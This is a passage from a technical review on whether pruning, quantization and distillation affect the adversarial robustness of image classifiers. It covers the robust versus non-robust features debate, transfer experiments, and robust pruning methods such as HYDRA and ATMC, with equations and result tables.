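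Greedy Adversarial Pruning may block transfer mostly by disrupting the network and forcing it to relearn the task differently, rather than in the way it was designed to. Deleting a weight changes it from $\theta_n$ to 0, so the loss on the adversarial examples changes by roughly $-\theta_n g_n$, where $g_n$ is the gradient for that weight. If the gradient is 2, deleting a weight of 0.3 lowers the loss by about 0.6, while deleting a weight of −0.3 raises it by the same amount. The method ignores the sign of the weight, so it deletes both. Randomly pruned networks also resisted transferred examples well at low compression ratios, which fits the idea that disruption and relearning block transfer.

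O'Brien Weiss and colleagues made the test attacks from training images, and the method also uses attacks on training images to choose which weights to delete. The results therefore show that pruning can remove errors on a known set of adversarial examples, but whether it protects new images needs a separate test. Attacks on the pruned copy still succeeded, so even for the training images, pruning appears to have changed which altered versions fool the network.

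With conventional pruning, too, accuracy on adversarial examples made for the original network usually rose with compression up to a point, then fell. The surplus-parameter hypothesis predicts this rise, but it also predicts a similar one under direct attack, where the researchers found no consistent pattern.

### Shared weights, shared errors or shared features

An attack that transfers between two networks shows that they share a vulnerability, but not where it came from. A pruned copy starts with the original's weights, and this alone may make it respond to perturbations in the same way. It may also reproduce the original's particular mistakes, which a distilled student can do even though it receives none of the weights. Or both networks may rely on the same non-robust features of the data, which is how *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) explains transfer. Architecture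 also matters. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-transferability* (2020) cites earlier work in which similar architectures shared more adversarial examples.

An experiment could separate these causes by attacking one original network and testing the same perturbations on three other networks with the same architecture. One would be a pruned copy of the original. The other two would start from new random weights, with one learning from the original's outputs and the other from the true labels. The experimenter should prune all three to the same density, match their clean accuracy, and keep the perturbations small enough that the attack does not fool every network. The table gives the transfer rates that each cause would produce alone.

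| Cause of transfer | Pruned copy | Trained on the original's outputs | Trained on the true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | High | Low | Low |
| Shared errors | High | High | Low |
| Shared features | High | High | High |

Several causes would probably contribute. Suppose the perturbations fooled the pruned copy on 80% of images, the network trained on the original's outputs on 65%, and the independently trained network on 60%. Features and architecture common to all the networks could then account for 60 points, imitation of the original's behaviour for another 5, and inherited weights for the remaining 15. Repeating the test with other architectures and with separate samples of training images would show how much of the 60 points comes from the data.

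Some of the evidence comes from research on fingerprinting, a way to prove that someone has copied a network. *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes perturbations optimised to fool networks derived from a source network (for example, by pruning it or training on its outputs) but not independently trained ones. They succeeded about 30 percentage points more often on derived networks than on independently trained ones. Their success rate fell when the derived networks had access to more true labels, which suggests that some of the shared weakness consists of the source's own errors. *High-Robustness, Low-Transferability Fingerprinting of Neural Networks* (2021) similarly aims for inputs that still work on pruned copies but not on unrelated networks.

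These results show that some vulnerability is inherited, but they overstate how much, because the optimisation searches specifically for perturbations that work across derived networks. Adversarial examples from an older fingerprinting method, IPGuard, fooled 17.61% of derived networks and almost the same share of independent ones (16.29%).

Failed transfer is equally ambiguous. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes two accurate models trained on the same specially constructed data. Each was vulnerable to different small perturbations, and an attacker had to combine them to fool both models. If a dataset contains several sets of predictive features, two networks can each depend on non-robust features and still share few adversarial examples. The poor transfer that Matachana and colleagues found on SVHN is therefore compatible with the feature explanation if pruning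 during training led the network to use different features.

The training objective also influences which features a network learns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) compares ordinary classifiers with networks trained on other objectives, such as reconstructing hidden parts of an image, and finds that adversarial examples hardly transfer between the groups, so features that are useful under one objective may be of little use under another. Ordinary pruning and quantization keep the original objective, so there is no particular reason to expect a compressed copy to stop using the original's features.

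## Experiments that trace vulnerability to predictive features in the data

Transfer tests compare one network with another, which makes it hard to separate the effect of shared weights from that of shared data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at MIT instead changed the training data and kept the training method the same. In one experiment, changing only the training images made ordinarily trained networks considerably more robust. In another, networks learned to classify ordinary photographs by training on adversarial examples whose labels looked wrong to people.

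Both results suggest that much of the vulnerability comes from patterns that help predict the label. Neither experiment involved compression, so explaining why compressed networks stay vulnerable requires a further argument.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. For a task with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, they scale every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if

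$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho$$

which means that its value tends to have the same sign as the label. It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if this remains true after the attacker has changed each input in the most damaging way:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in S}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

Here $S$ is again the set of permitted perturbations. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second, even with $\gamma = 0$.

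The same feature can be robust under one perturbation budget and non-robust under another. Suppose a feature has an average of 0.5 in the direction of the label. If the attacker can shift it by 0.2, an average of 0.3 remains and the feature is robustly useful. If the attacker can shift it by 0.8, the average becomes −0.3 and the feature points to the wrong class.

In this framework, a classifier computes a weighted sum of its features and predicts the sign of the total. Ordinary training gives weight to any feature that correlates with the label, whether or not an attacker can reverse that correlation.

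### Training images without fragile features

For the first experiment, Ilyas and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with an $l_2$ budget of 0.5. They then built a substitute for every training image, meant to contain only the features that this robust network used:

1. Record the robust network's activations in its last hidden layer for the original image.
2. Pick another training image at random as a starting point.
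3. Change the starting image by gradient descent, for 1,000 steps, until it produces nearly the same activations.
4. Give the result the original image's label.

The starting image is unrelated to the label. Patterns that the robust network ignores should carry over from the starting image, so they should no longer help predict the label. This assumes that gradient descent does not change those patterns, which is only approximately true. As a control, the researchers built a second dataset in the same way using an ordinarily trained network.

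The table shows how networks trained on each set did on the unmodified CIFAR-10 test images, with and without an $l_2$ attack.

| Training method and images | Clean | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images built from the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images built from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
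| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

The third network was trained without attacked images, yet it classified almost half of them correctly at the smaller budget. Networks with a different architecture from the one that supplied the activations gave the same results, so training on the images did not simply copy that network's weights.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) point out in *Discussion and Author Responses* that this result contradicts any claim that overparameterisation makes networks vulnerable regardless of the dataset. Surplus parameters alone are therefore not enough to cause the full weakness. They might still contribute to it, because the network trained on the new images remained far less robust than the adversarially trained one.

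Later tests found a smaller gain, especially under the $l_\infty$ norm. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with a 100-step PGD attack. At a budget of 3/255, training on the new images raised accuracy from 3.7% to 42.2%. At 8/255, accuracy was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* reports 12.37% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. With an $l_2$ budget of 0.5, however, accuracy under AutoAttack was 18.93%, not far below the original 21.85%, so gradient masking cannot explain most of the $l_2$ result.

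### Learning from images whose labels look wrong

The second experiment tests whether adversarial perturbations contain information about the class they make a model predict. For each CIFAR-10 training image, Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class and ran 100 steps of PGD, with an $l_2$ budget of 0.5, to make an ordinary ResNet-50 predict that class. They then relabeled the perturbed image as the target class. A photograph that still looks like a dog to any person might therefore have the label "frog".

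They made two such training sets. In one, they chose the target class at random. In the other, they always used the next class in the dataset's list, so every dog was labeled a frog and every frog a horse. They then trained networks from scratch on these sets and tested them on unperturbed photographs with their correct labels. They also did this with Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones.

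| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

If the perturbations were only noise, the network trained with random targets should do no better than guessing, which gives about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, because the visible content of its training images is unrelated to their labels.

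The next-class result is even harder to explain as noise. In that training set, the visible object predicts the label, but the label is the next class. A network that learned from the objects would therefore classify an ordinary frog as a horse, and its accuracy on the correct labels would be close to zero. The networks instead reached 43.7% accuracy. Only 16.2% of their predictions matched the next class, so the faint perturbations influenced them more than the visible objects did.

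A control experiment by Ilyas and colleagues supports this reading. They made another next-class set by attacking an adversarially trained network, whose predictions hardly change within the perturbation budget. These perturbations carried little information, so the network trained on this set learned from the visible content instead. It predicted the next class for 65.5% of the test images and the correct class for 5.8%.

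When a new network is trained on the perturbed images, its accuracy on ordinary test images shows that at least some of the perturbations contain patterns that occur naturally in the target class. Engstrom and colleagues consider in their replies the possibility that the attacked network merely responds strongly to a pattern unrelated to the classes in natural photographs. The new network would learn that pattern too, but this would not help it with unperturbed photographs. Crawford and colleagues replicated both results on CIFAR-10, with accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4%.

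### Why compression would keep non-robust features

Pruning, quantization and distillation all aim to preserve accuracy, and none of them measures whether a feature stays predictive under attack. If non-robust features contribute to the original network's accuracy, a compressed copy that is equally accurate has probably kept many of them.

The compressed network probably does not keep its accuracy by relying on robust features alone, although this is possible in principle. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 had 90.83% clean accuracy, against 95.25% for the ordinary one. A compressed network that still reaches 95% is therefore more accurate than the one whose training discouraged the use of non-robust features. But adversarial training may lower accuracy for other reasons, and Ilyas and colleagues describe an artificial dataset on which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust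 classifier exists but ordinary training fails to find it. The accuracy gap therefore suggests but does not prove that accurate networks need non-robust features.

A small model makes the argument concrete. Suppose that a classifier has $k$ inputs. Each equals 0.3 times the label (+1 or −1) plus independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single input is a poor guide to the label, so the classifier adds up all of them and predicts the sign. The sum has a mean of $0.3k$ in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{k}$, which gives

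$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.3k}{\sqrt{k}}\right) = \Phi(0.3\sqrt{k})$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. With 100 inputs the accuracy is $\Phi(3)$, or 99.9%. If pruning leaves 36 inputs, it is $\Phi(1.8)$, or 96.4%.

An attacker who shifts every input by $d$ against the label lowers the sum by $kd$. The $l_\infty$ distance to the decision boundary is therefore the sum divided by $k$, which averages 0.3 whatever the number of inputs. The same shift has an $l_2$ length of $d\sqrt{k}$, so the $l_2$ distance averages $0.3\sqrt{k}$. (Both averages count the distance as negative when the classifier is already wrong.)

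| | 100 inputs | 36 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 99.9% | 96.4% |
| Mean $l_\infty$ distance to the boundary | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Mean $l_2$ distance to the boundary | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Accuracy after a shift of 0.1 | 97.7% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy after a shift of 0.6 | 0.1% | 3.6% |

Pruning removed almost two thirds of the inputs but did not move the decision boundary further away. The most precise argument for compression as a defence was that it shortens the sum the attacker acts on, and pruning did shorten it. With a shift of 0.6 per input, the attacker can change the sum by 60 before pruning and by only 21.6 afterwards. But the average clean sum falls in the same proportion, from 30 to 10.8, so the attack still reverses its sign.

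Pruning raises accuracy under the large shift from 0.1% to 3.6% because the pruned classifier makes more errors on clean inputs, not because it is more robust. A shift of 0.6 turns an average of 0.3 into −0.3, so each classifier's accuracy under attack equals its error rate on clean inputs. With the smaller shift of 0.1, the pruned classifier loses about eight percentage points of accuracy and the full one about two.

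### When pruning favours one kind of feature

All the inputs in this model are equally fragile, so pruning cannot change the balance between robust and non-robust features. In a real network it might, even though compression methods don't aim to do so. Ilyas and colleagues analyse a model that helps to show how. Their two classes follow normal distributions with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and the best classifier predicts

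$$\text{sign}\big(x^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu\big)$$

When the inputs are independent, the classifier weights each one by its mean divided by its variance. An input that varies little can therefore receive a large weight even if its mean is tiny, and an attacker can reverse its sign with a tiny change. The paper proves that, for an attacker penalized for larger $l_2$ perturbations and a given total variance, the damage is smallest when the variance is the same in every direction. The classifier in this model has no surplus parameters, and its vulnerability comes from the shape of the data.

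The same formula for the weights shows that magnitude pruning can remove either kind of feature. Suppose we add one strong input to the 100 weak inputs above, with a mean of 2 times the label and a noise standard deviation of 1. The classifier gives each weak input a weight of 0.3 and the strong one a weight of 2. It is almost perfect on clean data, but a shift of 0.6 in every input cuts its accuracy to 4.3%. Pruning removes the smallest weights first, which here are those on the fragile inputs. With half of the weak inputs gone, clean accuracy is still 99.8% and accuracy under attack rises to 28%. With all of them gone, clean accuracy is 97.7% and accuracy under attack is 91.9%.

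Suppose instead that there are only two inputs. The first has a mean of 1, a standard deviation of 1 and a weight of 1; the second has a mean of 0.1, a standard deviation of 0.05 and a weight of 40. Clean accuracy is 98.7%, and an $l_2$ perturbation of 0.2 reduces it to 9%. Magnitude pruning removes the smaller weight, which belongs to the robust input. Clean accuracy then falls only to 97.7%, while accuracy under attack falls to 2.3%.

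Compression can therefore affect robust and non-robust features differently, even though its goal does not favor either. Experiments are needed to determine which case more closely resembles a deep network, since one weight there may serve many features. Merkle and colleagues measured small gains at 2-fold compression and large losses at 16-fold, which suggests that heavy pruning does more harm to whatever makes a network robust.

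### Leaked robust features

A network trained on perturbed images with random labels might also learn something about robust features. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) tested this possibility. Suppose a robust feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can change it by at most 0.1. Assigning new labels at random removes the feature's correlation with the label. But the attack then raises the feature slightly in every image newly labeled "cat" and lowers it slightly in every image newly labeled "dog". This restores a weak correlation, from which a network could learn that high values mean "cat".

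Goh trained a linear model on the random-target set using only ten features from a robust linear classifier. The model classified 23.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. This is a lower bound on leakage, because features from a robust deep network might reveal more. The total accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 63.3%. Goh instead compares the 23.5% with 88%, which is the Restricted ImageNet result, so leakage could account for a larger share of the CIFAR-10 accuracy than the comparison implies.

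On the next-class set, the same method gave 6.81%, below chance. Robust features in this set still indicate the original class, because the attacker cannot make them indicate the new one. Goh and Engstrom et al. both conclude that the next-class result stands. It is the better evidence for non-robust features, even though its accuracy is lower, at 43.7%.

### Adversarial examples that are only bugs

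Some adversarial examples teach a new network nothing useful. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made them by attacking one network while keeping ten others correct. If $f$ is the attacked network, $f_i$ are the ten others, $y$ is the true class and $t$ is the target, the attack minimises

$$L(f, x, t) + \mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i, x, y)\big]$$

All eleven networks were ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. An ordinary PGD attack follows the gradient towards the target class, and that direction partly reflects actual features of the class. The added term penalises changes that would also push the other networks towards predicting the target class.

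Nakkiran then tried the examples on a newly trained network, and also repeated the next-class experiment with them.

| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | Test accuracy after training on the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, $l_\infty$ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's attack, $l_\infty$ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| PGD, $l_2$ | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% |
| Nakkiran's attack, $l_2$ | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

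The modified attack fooled its target almost every time but hardly ever fooled a new network. Networks trained on its examples learned from the visible objects, giving the next class for 75.9% of test images under the $l_\infty$ version. Nakkiran calls such examples bugs, meaning errors of one particular classifier that don't reflect the data.

Engstrom and colleagues accept that bugs exist and say they never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to features, or to the dataset alone. They claim that fixing the bugs would not remove the vulnerability caused by non-robust features. They also note that when perturbations did not transfer between models, models trained on the perturbed data did not learn to classify ordinary data, as one would expect if adversarial examples transfer because models share features.

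This exchange matters for compression because bugs are the part of the problem most plausibly caused by surplus parameters. Even if pruning removed every bug, an attacker using ordinary PGD could still exploit non-robust features, so robust accuracy might rise a little against small perturbations and hardly at all against large ones.

Nakkiran also constructed a dataset in which excess flexibility does cause the vulnerability. Each image is entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight noise in every pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Because the pixel values are near −1 or +1, a linear classifier can withstand an $l_\infty$ perturbation of 0.9. When a ResNet18 was trained on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of them, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its prediction on almost every test image. To fit the wrong labels, the network had to give different answers to nearly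 identical images. When training stopped after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

This is the best case for the surplus-parameter hypothesis, because a network too small to memorise the wrong labels should stay robust. Pruning a finished network still might not help, because retraining on the same labels could restore the memorised exceptions unless the pruned network were too small to hold them. Stopping training early also solved the problem without removing any weights, so the problem came from what the network had to fit as well as from its size.

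How common bugs are depends on the perturbation budget. Crawford and colleagues tried to estimate the share of adversarial examples that are bugs by running each successful one through four other networks, which differed from the attacked network only in their random initialization. They measured how much the average output of the four changed between the clean and the perturbed image, and divided this by the usual difference between two clean images of the corresponding classes. A value near 0 indicates a bug, while a value near 1 means that the perturbation changed the other networks' output as much as replacing the image with one of the target class would.

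For an ordinary ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, 39.6% of successful adversarial examples scored below 0.1 at a perturbation budget of 3/255. The share fell to 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255, the budget most robustness studies use, so large perturbations seem to work almost entirely through features that other networks share. The method may overstate the number of bugs, because it counts a genuine feature as a bug if only the attacked network learned it.

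Training can reduce bugs without making features more robust. Crawford and colleagues also trained networks with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. At 3/255, the share of examples scoring below 0.1 fell from 39.6% to 16.2%. The average $l_\infty$ perturbation needed to change the shared features stayed at 0.013, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training, and accuracy under the 3/255 attack rose only from 3.7% to 7.5%.

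Light pruning could have a similar effect. Merkle and colleagues measured their small gain at a budget of 1/255, where bugs should be relatively common, but that result alone doesn't show whether pruning removed any.

### Doubts about what counts as a feature

The formal definition of a non-robust feature is too broad to settle the dispute by itself. In a second comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh constructs a feature by adding a robust, useful signal to a fragile, useless one. The sum correlates with the label, and an attacker can reverse that correlation, so the feature counts as useful and non-robust even though its fragile part predicts nothing. Nakkiran calls the definition vacuous, because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that gives the same values on natural data.

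This is a serious problem for compression. A network that detects ears reliably but also has surplus parameters that respond wildly to unnatural inputs would fit Goh's construction. The same weakness would then be explained both by a non-robust feature, under the definition, and by the extra parameters, under the surplus-parameter hypothesis.

The next-class experiment can distinguish the two cases. If only the useless part were fragile, the attack would change that part and leave the ear signal tied to the original class. A new network would then learn to connect ears with the wrong label and fail on ordinary photographs. As Engstrom and colleagues argue, the networks' success shows that the fragile part was predictive. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence than the definition that inspired it.

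*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* questions how widely these features are useful by also testing them on learning methods that do not use labels, including one that matches two altered versions of the same picture. For each method, the researchers trained one network on ordinary images and another on images built to contain only robust or only non-robust features. They then trained a simple linear classifier on each network's internal representation and divided the second classifier's accuracy by the first's.

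On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, non-robust features gave a ratio of 0.645 under supervised learning but only 0.074 when the network learned by matching altered pictures. The paper concludes that non-robust features resemble shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

That conclusion weakens the claim that non-robust features are a basic property of images, but it barely affects the argument about compression, because ordinary pruning and quantization keep the supervised objective.

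Crawford and colleagues examined why networks trained on images built from a robust network still fail at a budget of 8/255, and found that fewer than 10% of the successful attacks scored as bugs. The networks had apparently learned non-robust features even from images meant to exclude them. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests one explanation, that the two kinds of feature are entangled, with robust features built out of non-robust ones. If so, compression cannot simply discard the non-robust features and keep the robust ones, because they share some components.

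### What pruned networks lose

*What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) provides the most direct evidence about what compression changes. Hooker and colleagues trained 30 networks from random starts for each level of pruning, removing weights gradually during training. They also trained unpruned networks and tested three kinds of quantization. A ResNet-50 with 90% of its weights removed lost only about four percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet, but the drop was uneven across the 1,000 classes.

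| Compression on ImageNet | Accuracy | Classes with a significant relative change | Images whose usual prediction changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 50% of weights removed | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 90% of weights removed | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit numbers | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit integers | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

The last column counts what Hooker and colleagues call pruning identified exemplars, which are images where the compressed networks' most common prediction differs from that of the uncompressed networks. At 90% pruning, these images make up about 10% of the test set.

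Compression probably didn't cause all of this disagreement. Rounding to 16 bits should hardly alter a network, and accuracy fell by only 0.03 points, yet the usual prediction changed for more than 2,000 images. Random variation between groups of networks could explain a similar number in every row. Removing 90% of the weights would then account for roughly 3,000 images.

The affected images are mostly hard to classify. Uncompressed networks classified only 39.81% of a sample of them correctly. In a study, 85 participants judged that 43.55% of the affected images required distinguishing between very similar classes, such as two kinds of crab, compared with 8.9% of other images. They also judged that 20.05% of the affected images had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 8.9% of the others. Hooker and colleagues conclude that pruning mainly damages performance on rare and unusual cases.

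This pattern fits the idea that compressed networks keep the most widely useful features and lose those that matter for only a few images. But two networks can give the same label using different features. If the original network recognised frogs by a faint texture and the pruned one recognised them by their outline, the two would agree on nearly every ordinary frog, so neither accuracy nor the number of changed predictions would reveal the difference.

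Hooker and colleagues also found that pruned networks were more sensitive than unpruned ones to blur, noise and fog, and to a set of unaltered photographs chosen because they mislead classifiers. The difference grew with the amount of pruning. Ilyas and colleagues expect random noise to damage non-robust features more than robust ones. If they are right, the result for noise is weak evidence that heavily pruned networks depend on non-robust features at least as much as unpruned ones do. But reduced redundancy would explain the result equally well, since a network with fewer weights has fewer ways to average out noise, as in the model with 36 inputs.

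### From inference to a direct test

The claim that compressed networks keep the same non-robust features as their originals is an inference from the argument about accuracy and from the transfer of adversarial examples to compressed copies. Ilyas and colleagues showed that ordinary networks use such features, but did not test compressed ones. Hooker and colleagues studied compressed networks, but compared their predictions rather than the features used to make them.

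Studies of representation similarity, which compare two networks' hidden activations on the same inputs, could add only indirect support, because networks that respond alike to clean images may still react differently to small perturbations. Rehman and Shafique's comparison of gradients is more direct, but similar gradients do not show that the shared directions help predict the label.

Repeating the next-class experiment on a pruned copy of a network could supply the missing evidence. An experimenter would attack the copy, relabel the perturbed images with the target classes, and train a new network on them. If the new network classified ordinary photographs about as well as one trained on attacks against the original, the copy must still use predictive non-robust features. If the new network's accuracy were close to zero even though attacks on the copy still succeeded, the remaining weakness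 would consist mostly of bugs.

To test whether they are the same features, an experimenter could make two sets of perturbations that fool the original network. The first set would also fool a group of independently trained networks, while the second, made with Nakkiran's method, would fool only the original. If pruning removes bugs but keeps shared features, the first set should fool the pruned copy and the second should not. If both sets fool it, the copy has kept the original's own errors along with the features. The two sets would need to fool the original equally often and by a similar margin, since otherwise the copy might resist one set only because its perturbations were weaker.

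## Compressing a network with a robust training objective

Ordinary pruning and quantization reduce the number or precision of the weights but keep a loss that rewards only accuracy on clean images. Other researchers have shrunk networks just as much using a loss that also rewards resistance to attack. Image classifiers trained this way can lose 90–99% of their weights and still keep 35–50% accuracy under attacks that reduce ordinarily trained networks of any size to about zero. If surplus parameters caused the weakness, the choice of loss should matter little in networks this small. Training for robustness does lower accuracy on clean images, most of all in the smallest networks.

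### Where the mask enters the objective

Adversarial training looks for weights $\theta$ that keep the loss low under the worst permitted perturbation. Pruning adds a second choice, the mask $m$ that decides which weights stay. *Adversarial Pruning* writes the combined problem as

$$m^* \in \underset{\|m\|_0 \le k}{\arg\min} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta \odot m,\; x_i + \delta_i,\; y_i)$$

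where $\|m\|_0$ is the number of ones in the mask and $k$ is the number of weights to keep. Without the inner maximum, this is ordinary pruning. With it, the attacker works against the pruned network $\theta \odot m$, so the best mask keeps the weights that lower the loss under attack.

The two-input classifier from the previous section has one robust input and one more accurate but fragile input. Suppose that compression can keep only one. Keeping the fragile input gives 97.7% clean accuracy and 2.3% accuracy under an $l_2$ perturbation of 0.2. Keeping the robust input gives 84.1% clean accuracy and 78.8% under the same perturbation. Both choices leave a classifier with one weight, but an ordinary objective selects the fragile input and a robust objective selects the robust one, which lowers clean accuracy by almost 14 points.

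A real network has too many possible masks to try them all, so researchers approximate. The simplest approximation is to train adversarially, delete the smallest weights, and train adversarially again. The robust loss then shapes the weights, but it affects which ones are deleted only indirectly, through their size.

### Learning which weights to keep

Sehwag, Wang and colleagues, in *HYDRA* (2020), use the robust loss for the choice of mask as well. Their method has five steps:

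1. Train the full network adversarially.
2. Give every weight an importance score. The starting score is the weight itself, divided by the largest weight in its layer and multiplied by $\sqrt{6/\text{fan-in}}$, where fan-in is the number of inputs to each unit.
3. Freeze the weights and adjust only the scores, by gradient descent on the adversarial loss, for 20 epochs. The network makes its predictions with the $k$ top-scoring weights, but every score receives an update, so a weight that is currently out can return.
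4. Keep the weights whose scores are largest in magnitude and delete the rest.
5. Train the remaining weights adversarially for another 100 epochs.

The table compares this with two alternatives for VGG16 on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts, at a budget of 8/255. The full network scored 82.7% and 51.9%.

| Weights removed | HYDRA | Smallest weights removed | Compact network trained from scratch |
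|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80.5% / 49.5% | 78.8% / 47.7% | 74.7% / 45.6% |
| 95% | 78.9% / 48.7% | 76.7% / 45.2% | 71.5% / 42.3% |
| 99% | 73.2% / 41.7% | 63.2% / 34.1% | 34.4% / 24.6% |

All three columns use adversarial training, so the difference between the first two measures only the benefit of choosing the mask with the robust loss. That benefit is 1.8 points of robust accuracy when 90% of the weights are pruned and 7.6 points when 99% are pruned. On a Wide ResNet with 99% pruned, it was 11.2 points. Even the cruder method kept 34.1% robust accuracy with 1% of the weights, so most of the robustness comes from the adversarial training before and after pruning.

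HYDRA also depends on weight size more than the contrast suggests, because its scores start out proportional to the weights. When Sehwag and colleagues started from random scores instead, robust accuracy at 90% pruning was about 45%, lower than when the smallest weights were simply deleted. The learned scores work best as corrections to a ranking by size. HYDRA still removes most very small weights, but it keeps some of them over larger ones.

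### Robust networks hidden in fragile ones

Sehwag and colleagues also ran the mask search on an ordinarily trained VGG16, which had 95.0% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. They used the adversarial loss to choose half of its weights to remove, and did not retrain the rest. The remaining network had 43.5% robust accuracy.

Deleting weights was the only change, and it made the network far more robust, but this is not good evidence for the surplus-parameter hypothesis because choosing which weights to delete was itself a form of training. Keeping or deleting each of several million weights allows an enormous number of possible networks, and the search used attacked images to pick one that resists attack. Earlier work that Sehwag and colleagues build on had found accurate subnetworks inside networks with random weights, and nobody would say that the deleted weights there had been hiding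 an accurate classifier. Ordinary pruning removes just as many weights from trained networks, but the resulting robustness is far below 43.5%.

The figure comes from PGD, so it needs confirmation. *Adversarial Pruning* retested RST, a related method that searches for a robust mask in a network with random weights, and measured accuracy between 14% and 17% for ResNet18 under AutoAttack. The retest results were about 15 points below the method's published ones, so the low accuracy may be partly due to a failed reproduction.

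### Shrinking the network during adversarial training

HYDRA prunes a finished network. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, had already combined the two processes, in part because they found that adversarially trained networks have fewer weights near zero than ordinary ones and so seem harder to prune afterwards. They used the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits a constrained problem into two easier ones. It keeps two copies of the weights. One copy, $\theta$, follows the training loss, while the other, $z$, must satisfy the limit on size. Training minimises

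$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big] + \frac{\rho}{2}\,\|\theta - z + u\|^2$$

where $u$ accumulates the gap between the copies over time and $\rho$ sets how hard the penalty pulls them together.

Suppose a layer has weights 0.9 and 0.1 and may keep only one. The compressed copy $z$ is (0.9, 0), and the penalty pulls the second weight towards zero. If the network becomes easy to attack without that weight, the adversarial loss pushes it back up, and it may eventually replace the first as the weight that is kept. The smallest weights are still removed at the end, but by then the adversarial loss has influenced which weights are small.

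*Model Compression with Adversarial Robustness* extends the idea to three kinds of compression at once, in a framework called ATMC. It replaces each weight matrix with

$$W = UV + C$$

and limits the total number of nonzero entries in $U$, $V$ and $C$. The product $UV$ can capture structure that many rows of $W$ share, while $C$ stores individual exceptions. A second limit allows at most $2^b$ distinct nonzero values in each matrix, which is a form of $b$-bit quantization in which training also chooses the values.

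The researchers compared ATMC with a sequential method, which trains a network adversarially, removes its smallest weights and trains it adversarially again. With a ResNet34 on CIFAR-10 cut to 0.5% of its size, about 105,000 stored values instead of 21 million, ATMC reached 75.7% clean and 48.8% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255. The sequential method reached 73.0% and 45.7%. Using 8 bits per value instead of 32 lowered ATMC's accuracy by less than a point on either measure. The advantage of joint optimisation grew under extreme compression. At a smaller budget of 4/255, a ResNet101 cut to 0.08% of its size kept 43.5% robust accuracy with ATMC and 32.5% with the sequential method. The researchers measured robust accuracy with the same 7-step PGD they used in training, so a stronger attack would probably lower all these robust accuracies.

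The paper's experiments don't establish its other conclusion, that ordinary compression has a "hidden price". It bases this on networks trained and pruned without adversarial examples, which did badly under attack. But those networks had no defence before pruning either, and none of the seven comparison methods was an uncompressed network with ordinary training. The results show what happens without the robust objective, but they are little evidence of what pruning did to robustness.

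In *Adversarial Neural Pruning with Latent Vulnerability Suppression*, Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2019) instead prune the features that an attack distorts most. They conjecture that distortion of a network's internal features is the main cause of its vulnerability, so they also add a term to the training loss to keep this distortion low. They report higher accuracy than earlier methods on both adversarial and clean examples, with a fraction of the parameters.

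Removing the fragile parts of a network can make it more robust, as in the earlier example with one strong input and a hundred weak ones. But the extra loss term could produce much of the gain without any pruning, so measuring how much the pruning contributes requires a comparison with an unpruned network trained with the same term.

### Why small networks fail when trained from scratch

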